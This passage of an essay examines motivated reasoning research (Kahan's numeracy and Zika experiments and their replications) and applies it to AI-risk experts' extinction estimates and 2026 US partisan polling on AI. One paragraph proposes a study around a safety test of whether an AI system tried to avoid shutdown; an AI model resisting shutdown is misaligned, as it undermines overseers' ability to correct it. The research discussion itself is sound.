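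The same text clearly affected people differently, but the experiment doesn't show that they were protecting their standing with their friends. Hardly anyone's friends had a position on nanotechnology. A reader who believes that companies often hide the dangers of their products could have found the paragraphs about risk more convincing for that reason alone.

### The gun control table

In spring 2013, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy and a problem about the results of an imaginary study. For some people the study was about whether a new skin cream made rashes better or worse, and for others it was about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were always the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings for half the people, which reversed the right answer. In the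 version below, the ban reduces crime.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants did not see the last column and had to work it out. They needed to compare percentages because the study included 298 cities with a ban and only 128 without one. Crime fell in 75 ÷ 298 ≈ 25% of the cities with a ban and in 21 ÷ 128 ≈ 16% of the others, which is evidence for the ban. Someone who looked only at the raw counts could wrongly conclude that the ban increased crime, because 223 is much bigger than 75 or 107. With the headings swapped, crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without, which is evidence against it.

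The problem was so hard that 59% of participants got it wrong, which is worse than guessing. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% got the skin cream problem right but only 57% got the gun control problem right. Liberal Democrats did better on the gun control problem when the right answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the right answer was that it increased crime. The two groups did not differ meaningfully on the skin cream problem.

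More surprisingly, numeracy seemed to make the political bias worse. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people whose politics matched the correct answer with people whose politics matched the wrong one. The first group was 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly among people who scored 3 out of 9 for numeracy, and 45 points more likely among those who scored 7.

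Kahan and colleagues attribute this to when people choose to make an effort. In their account, everyone accepts a quick reading of the table if they like the answer and looks harder if they don't, but only the numerate can then find the mistake. However, the 20-point difference (25 versus 45 points) had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

### Giving the Zika virus a side

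Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, tried to create a division over Zika, a virus that spreads through mosquitoes and sex and can cause birth defects. Americans already disagreed about guns, but there was very little division over Zika. In April and May 2016, 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories about the virus, all of which gave the same health advice. One had a neutral headline about public health, one began with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and one began with a campaign group's warning that immigrants could.

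The table shows how worried the two most opposed groups were, in standard deviations above or below the average for everyone.

| Story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| Immigration | 0.16 | −0.05 |

The groups differed by 0.45 standard deviations even after the neutral story. The gap grew to about 0.75 after the global warming story. After the immigration story, the hierarchical individualists were more worried than the other group.

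The stories also affected which false statements people believed. When fear of the virus suited their outlook, participants who scored well on a test of scientific reasoning were 27 percentage points more likely to say, wrongly, that Europe had a Zika outbreak. The stories made almost no difference for those with average scores. The high scorers were also 21 points more likely to believe that infected people always soon have symptoms. Believing this is dangerous, however alarming it may sound, because someone without symptoms would then think they could not pass on the virus.

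The stories did not change support for measures against Zika, perhaps because support was already very high. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika*, the researchers urged health agencies to inform people quickly, before most had formed a view.

This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the nanotechnology study, because the researchers randomly assigned the political theme. But the theme also gave people different reasons to worry. Someone who doubts that the planet is warming has a good reason to doubt that warming will bring mosquitoes north. That doubt would not easily explain the mistakes about symptoms, though distrust of the campaign group might have made readers dismiss the rest of the story too.

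### Attempts to repeat the numeracy result

The finding that numeracy makes political bias worse has not replicated well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people after publishing their analysis plan, and did not find the effect in general. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. They reported a motivated numeracy effect, but the most numerate people were not more polarised than the rest. An Australian team did reproduce the original result with climate change as the topic.

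Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters responded to early failed replications by arguing that the samples were too small and did not represent typical Americans. To meet that objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study. They checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Each person got a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, the police or taxes.

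People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them equally whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original subject, the pattern was reversed, with a bias of 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 among the more numerate half.

The finding that people read the table correctly more often when they welcome the answer is much more reliable. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments on whether people judge information more kindly when it favours their political side. The average correlation was 0.245, so whether the information favoured their side explained about 6% of the variation in judgements. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

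The gap over climate change did widen with scientific knowledge in Kahan's 2012 survey, but these replications weaken his explanation that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their group. The more recent study *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two fictitious studies, but it was inconclusive about whether numeracy affected how strongly people favoured the result that matched their own attitude.

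Making the problem easier may help too. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that people's bias fell significantly when they saw a simplified version. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, drew the proportions as lines of equal length, each split by colour into the share of rises and the share of falls. This raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, with similar gains on the skin cream and gun control problems.

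### Rational people can disagree about the same evidence

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often cannot show that reasoning is politically motivated. Democrats and Republicans differ in both what they want to be true about gun control and what they believe about it. When researchers change which side a study supports, they change both whether readers like its result and whether readers find it plausible.

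Suppose that Maya thinks there is an 80% chance that handgun bans reduce crime, and Owen thinks there is a 20% chance. Neither minds which is true. They read a study that says bans reduce crime. Beforehand, each saw a 50% chance that the study was sound, in which case it would certainly find the truth, and a 50% chance that it was worthless, in which case either result was equally likely. By Bayes' rule:

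Maya: P(sound | result) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

Owen: P(sound | result) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

Maya and Owen read the same study and followed the same rule, and both became more confident that bans work, Maya moving from 80% to 92% and Owen from 20% to 43%. But Maya now trusts the study twice as much as Owen does, so an experimenter who saw only their ratings of it might think they were defending their sides. People's beliefs can also rationally move apart, for instance if one person trusts the author and the other thinks the author usually lies.

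Druckman and McGrath (2019) make a similar argument about climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. They think the evidence is equally consistent with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

The objection seems weaker against the gun control table, because people only had to interpret the numbers in it. Owen's doubts about bans shouldn't affect how he divides 75 by 298. But beliefs can affect how carefully people check their answers, just as an accountant who expects a profit and finds a loss will go through the figures again, whatever her friends think.

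Yu and Opfer found some evidence for this in their sample of 1,000 Americans. Prior beliefs produced the motivated numeracy effect, but political identity did not. Numeracy helped people more when the table supported what they already thought, both for gun control and for skin cream, which is not a partisan issue. However, Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis in advance, and their participants did no better overall than guessing.

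### Replies to the objection

In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan accepts that failing to change one's mind is not proof of a motive. He places the bias in how much weight people give to new evidence. One of his replies is to study new subjects such as nanotechnology, about which people have hardly any beliefs already. But they still have beliefs about technology in general, which could have the same effect.

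Another reply is to measure people's prior beliefs and control for them. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points. Prior belief is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage. But a quick survey question is an imprecise measure of belief, so the remaining advantage could still come from politically linked beliefs that the question missed.

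Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, ran four studies with 4,010 people in total. Some participants rated the quality of a scientific study before they knew its result, and others rated it afterwards. The first group's ratings could not depend on whether the result was welcome, so they served as an impartial standard. Preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased the second group's ratings relative to that standard.

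The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment to make prior beliefs irrelevant. He asked people questions with political implications and had them give guesses they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and they had to estimate which. Since they thought both answers equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about the source's honesty. They still trusted the source more when the message favoured their party.

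Together these results are good evidence that what people want to be true affects their judgement, at least modestly. They are weaker evidence that people reason this way to stay in good standing with their group. The participants answered privately, and someone might enjoy good news about her party even if nobody else knew what she believed. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the participants that members of their group would see their answers. If people are protecting their standing, the bias should be larger in that half.

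Some apparent loyalty to a party may be a shortcut that people use mainly when they have little other information. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, report two large experiments on how much people's opinions follow their party's position. Giving people information about a policy weakened the party's influence, but getting them to think harder did not.

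### From voters to AI specialists

None of these experiments tested people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe for a living. Some of the conditions for identity-protective cognition are stronger among them than among ordinary voters. Where colleagues are also friends, as in Berkeley, reaching an unwelcome conclusion could harm a researcher far more than an opinion on gun control harms a voter. The evidence also leaves more room for interpretation, because nobody can check a p(doom) estimate with a calculator, as they could the answer to the gun control table.

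But specialists can't assume that their beliefs make no difference. In the earlier example, a researcher's safety work would lower the risk from 20% to 19.999%. That hardly changes her own chance of survival, so if she cares only about herself, her friends' approval will probably matter more to her. It also saves an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive, which gives her a very strong reason to be right if she cares about everyone. Paul Christiano's judgement presumably has even more influence, because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

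Specialists also have professional reputations to protect, which can give them a reason to be accurate. An AI researcher who misreads a table of test results will probably hear about it from colleagues. Estimates of extinction risk get no such correction, so concern for reputation may do much more to keep short-term forecasts accurate than to keep p(doom) estimates accurate.

The best evidence on professionals comes from law. In 2016 Kahan and other colleagues gave legal problems to 253 American judges and to members of the public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left water containers in a nature reserve had broken a law against littering. Some read that the people were helping immigrants, and others read that they were building a border fence. Members of the public tended to divide by worldview, but the judges mostly agreed. On subjects outside the law, such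 as climate change, the judges divided by worldview much as the public did.

If AI researchers are similar, their training should guard them against reasoning to protect their group when they use methods the whole field accepts to assess an experiment. It may guard them much less when they estimate the chance of extinction, because the field has no accepted method for that.

Many people in AI safety also admire those who change their minds in public, as Carlsmith did in a note raising his own estimate. Among such people, following the evidence can improve a person's standing. But they may reward some changes more than others. Carlsmith's estimate moved towards those of his worried colleagues, and a researcher whose estimate fell sharply might be less welcome. A study of how forum users respond to revisions in each direction could test this.

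Studying P(doom) could also help researchers separate wishful thinking from group loyalty, which experiments on gun control confound. A Democrat who wants a handgun ban to work usually has friends who want the same, so both motives favour the same answer. A worried AI researcher presumably hopes that AI is safe, but agreeing with her colleagues means concluding that it is dangerous. Using Celniker and Ditto's design, researchers could ask her to rate the methods of a safety test either before or after she learns whether the AI system tried to avoid being shut down. Once researchers account for her prior beliefs, wishful thinking should raise her rating if the system did not try to avoid shutdown, and loyalty should raise it if the system did.

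## Party politics and public beliefs about AI catastrophe

Researchers often study group loyalty with questions about gun control because Americans already divide over it by party. They divide much less over AI, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans seems to have grown during 2026. A belief becomes a party marker when hearing it helps people guess how somebody votes. This can happen even if hardly anyone identifies as a doomer or an accelerationist, because people may adopt their party's view.

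### What Americans told pollsters

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

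The same month, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked what AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

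*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that all used random samples, because the wording of a single poll can mislead. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap depended a good deal on the question. When the Pew Research Center offered "equally concerned and excited" as a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In an Ipsos poll with no middle answer, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

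### Worry is not a probability

These figures measure concern, not p(doom). How concerned people are depends on both how likely they think an event is and how bad it would be, and extinction is bad enough that even a small probability can worry people. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. Roser restates the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk, which is probably close, but the figure doesn't measure how large they think the risk is.

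The share falls as the wording gets closer to a probability. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in October, 33% of adults in the Ipsos poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Even "high risk" is vague, since one sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project considered 1% a high risk and would have had to give the same answer as Eliezer Yudkowsky.

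Many voters who answered "likely" had probably never thought of a number and picked the answer that best matched their unease. If they had all meant more than 50%, over a quarter of voters would have had a p(doom) ten times the median among AI researchers, which seems less plausible.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, points out that only 6% of the voters in that survey named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, while about 2% thought it likely and did. Roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction therefore named AI, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Voters who expected extinction were barely more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue.

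A person can worry about extinction and still put rent and hospital bills first, so "don't care" is too strong. But a belief that affects someone's priorities so little is unlikely to be a large part of their identity. The survey also predates September's resignations and warnings, and the share of people who rank AI highly may have risen since.

Many people who worry about AI may be thinking of human misuse rather than an AI takeover. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

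### How far apart the parties are

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the level of concern being measured. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) found almost no difference between the parties in the share of people who thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a 24-percentage-point gap in the share who called the risks "very serious".

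| View (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (published July) | 85% | 84% | 1 | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| More concerned than excited about AI (June) | 56% | 49% | 7 | Roser |
| High risk of human extinction (October) | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC News |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
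| The risks of AI are very serious (September) | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| High risk of more economic inequality (October) | 66% | 36% | 30 | ABC News |

In the Ipsos poll, the parties differed about twice as much over inequality as over extinction, and they were arguing about inequality long before AI. The gap over extinction is also far smaller than the 64-point gap over climate change described earlier, although the climate figure leaves out the moderates in each party.

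A person's opinion about extinction risk is therefore weak evidence of their party. Even among Democrats, 60% did not call the risk high. Among equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, someone who sees a high risk of extinction has a 40 / (40 + 24) ≈ 63% chance of being a Democrat, and someone who doesn't has a 56% chance of being a Republican.

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by June 2026 Democrats were the more worried party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. The Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023, which implies about 59% then, while the Democratic share had risen from 46%. The change from a 13-point Republican lead in 2023 to a seven-point Democratic lead in 2026 is much too large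 to be sampling error.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar change on the question closest to p(doom). Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives' concern might have fallen if they were reacting against liberals, but it barely changed.

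It is less clear whether the parties moved apart during 2026. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. The gap was 12 points in a late July YouGov poll and 22 in AP-NORC's September poll. But if a poll reaches 400 people from each party, chance could plausibly explain a change in the gap of up to about nine points, so the rise from five to 12 could be noise. The AP-NORC figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's, because the wording was slightly different and AP-NORC recruits at random, while YouGov surveys people who have signed up to answer its questions.

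One possible cause of the longer trend is the change of president in January 2025. People may worry less about a powerful technology when they trust the government in charge of it, and Pew found that in 2025 the parties differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI. Democrats may also have been reacting to Donald Trump's friendly relations with the leaders of technology companies. Or liberals may have paid more attention to news about AI itself. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

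### Politicians, money and the word "doomer"

Republican leaders have repeatedly signaled to their supporters that fear of AI belongs to the other side. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That August David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to forecasts that AI would rapidly improve itself and leave one company far ahead. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News.

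Sacks named the forecast he was criticising after a group of people. The label is useful to opponents of regulation because it can be applied both to Roman Yampolskiy and to a senator who wants safety tests and puts the chance of extinction at 1%. A voter who hears it doesn't learn which of the senator's beliefs is supposed to be wrong.

Trump has given mixed cues. He opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, but in late September he met the heads of technology companies at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. A Republican who takes cues from the president could conclude that the danger is imaginary, or that it is real and he is dealing with it.

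Money adds to the pressure on candidates. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other wealthy investors and executives put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both that group and the industry's main campaign fund set up separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, probably to have allies in whichever party won. This makes the spending less likely to push the parties apart than if each side had backed only one party.

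Safety groups also pay for persuasion outside elections. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on dangers from AI, funds online creators to make videos and other material about these dangers. This could reach people who never read a newspaper. It could also link belief in these dangers to particular personalities, whose audiences may lean one way politically. Critics can describe the concern as a product of the funding, but the same complaint applies to AI companies and their supporters, who also pay for publicity.

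Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so from January a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president over AI. The parties' roles were reversed in 1997, when their supporters began to move apart over climate change. If the two parties' leaders take opposite sides on AI catastrophe, polls in 2027 should begin to show a similar split among their supporters.

### Splits within the parties

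So far, political leaders have not split consistently along party lines over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, although the White House had supported the idea. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI submit their systems to a federal testing programme. A month later Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports building it.

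Democrats also disagree among themselves. In 2024 California's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a safety bill for the most powerful AI models. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it. He signed a milder law a year later. Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats in the Senate, wants to ban superintelligence.

Voters seem to have noticed that neither party has a settled position. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. People who don't know or don't like their party's position on a subject have little reason to treat that position as part of being a Democrat or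 a Republican.

### Jobs, children and data centres

Much of the opposition to AI has nothing to do with p(doom). Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but only to say he didn't know where AI would end up. Stephanie Stewart, who teaches science in Utah and uses AI to prepare lessons, wanted protection for children and for privacy. She called herself a moderate and had little faith in anyone in Washington.

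Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, unite people more easily than the risk of extinction does because they affect the people who live nearby. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed and 21% in favour at about the same time, but it offered a neutral answer, which 30% chose. A farmer and a researcher who puts p(doom) at 60% may both want a council to reject a data centre, for quite different reasons.

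This coalition could slow the growth of camps based on estimates. Theusch and Stewart have no estimate for anyone to mock, and a politician can win their support without mentioning superintelligence. But a broad coalition can become partisan too. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their jobs or some of their hours because of AI. That 18-point gap is slightly larger than the gap over extinction in the Ipsos poll. If the debate about AI becomes mainly about workers and rich companies, belief in catastrophe may become a Democratic position because people associate it with those issues, even though nothing about extinction favours one party.

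### What a party cue can do

To find out whether leaders cause such a division, researchers randomly vary what people hear about a leader's position. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope did this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), using Trump because he had at different times supported both liberal and conservative policies on the same subjects. Republicans who heard that he supported the liberal policy became more likely to support it, and those who heard that he supported the conservative policy moved toward that one. People who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him.

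Arguments can still persuade people who know their party leader's position, however. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans. Learning their party leader's position often changed people's views more than the message did. But the message was about as persuasive when the leader disagreed with it as when people weren't told the leader's position.

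Barber and Pope did not ask about AI, but their method would suit it well because Trump has both called the warnings a hoax and asked companies to police themselves. Researchers could show some Republicans the hoax statement, some the request to companies and some neither, then ask everyone for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Suppose that 30% of Republicans who read neither statement saw a high risk, compared with 22% of those who read the hoax statement. This eight-point effect would be half the present gap between the parties, and the experiment would need about 470 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

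A fair test would also give Democrats a statement from one of their own leaders. It should include at least one leader who takes an unexpected position, such as a Republican senator warning of extinction, because a warning from Hawley may persuade Republicans who would be put off by the same words from Sanders. Asking participants for both a probability and a level of concern would show whether they had changed their estimate or only how worried they wanted to sound.

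### Britain and other countries

American party politics can't explain worry about AI in other countries. A Pew survey of 37 countries found pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup found that people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to fear more for the future, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

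British politicians have given voters much less reason to link fear of AI with one party. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and founded an institute to test advanced models. The Labour government that replaced his in 2024 kept the institute but changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. In December 2025, more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament, including Labour and Conservative politicians, supported a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

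The British Social Attitudes survey described earlier found that British voters' attitudes to AI vary with their political outlook, but it did not cover the chance of extinction. If pollsters asked the same extinction question in Britain and the United States every year, and the party gap grew only in the United States, that would be fairly good evidence that American leaders were widening it. The comparison would be imperfect because Britain has more parties and fewer large AI companies.

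### Signs to look for in future polls

A widening gap between Democrats and Republicans would show that belief in AI catastrophe was becoming a marker of party identity. The clearest sign would be a gap that grew steadily each time the same pollster repeated a question with the same wording. The evidence would be stronger if the gap grew most among people who follow politics closely, because they hear the most cues from party leaders.

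When people say how worried they are about AI, they may only be expressing their opinion of whoever is in power. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023, under Joe Biden, and less worried in 2026, under Donald Trump. If a Democrat becomes president in 2029 and the parties change places again, worry about AI will look like a reflection of how people feel about the government. If Democrats remain more worried, or the gap keeps growing, views on AI risk have probably become part of what it means to support each party.

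An identity based on AI itself would produce different poll results, because it would cut across the parties as Leave and Remain did. To detect it, pollsters would have to ask people which side they belong to, with "neither" as an option, and ask the same people again a year later. If the share choosing a side rose in both parties, and people chose the same side both times, that would be good evidence that such an identity had formed. A rise from 73% to 85% in the share who are concerned would not be good evidence, because most of those people might still choose "neither".
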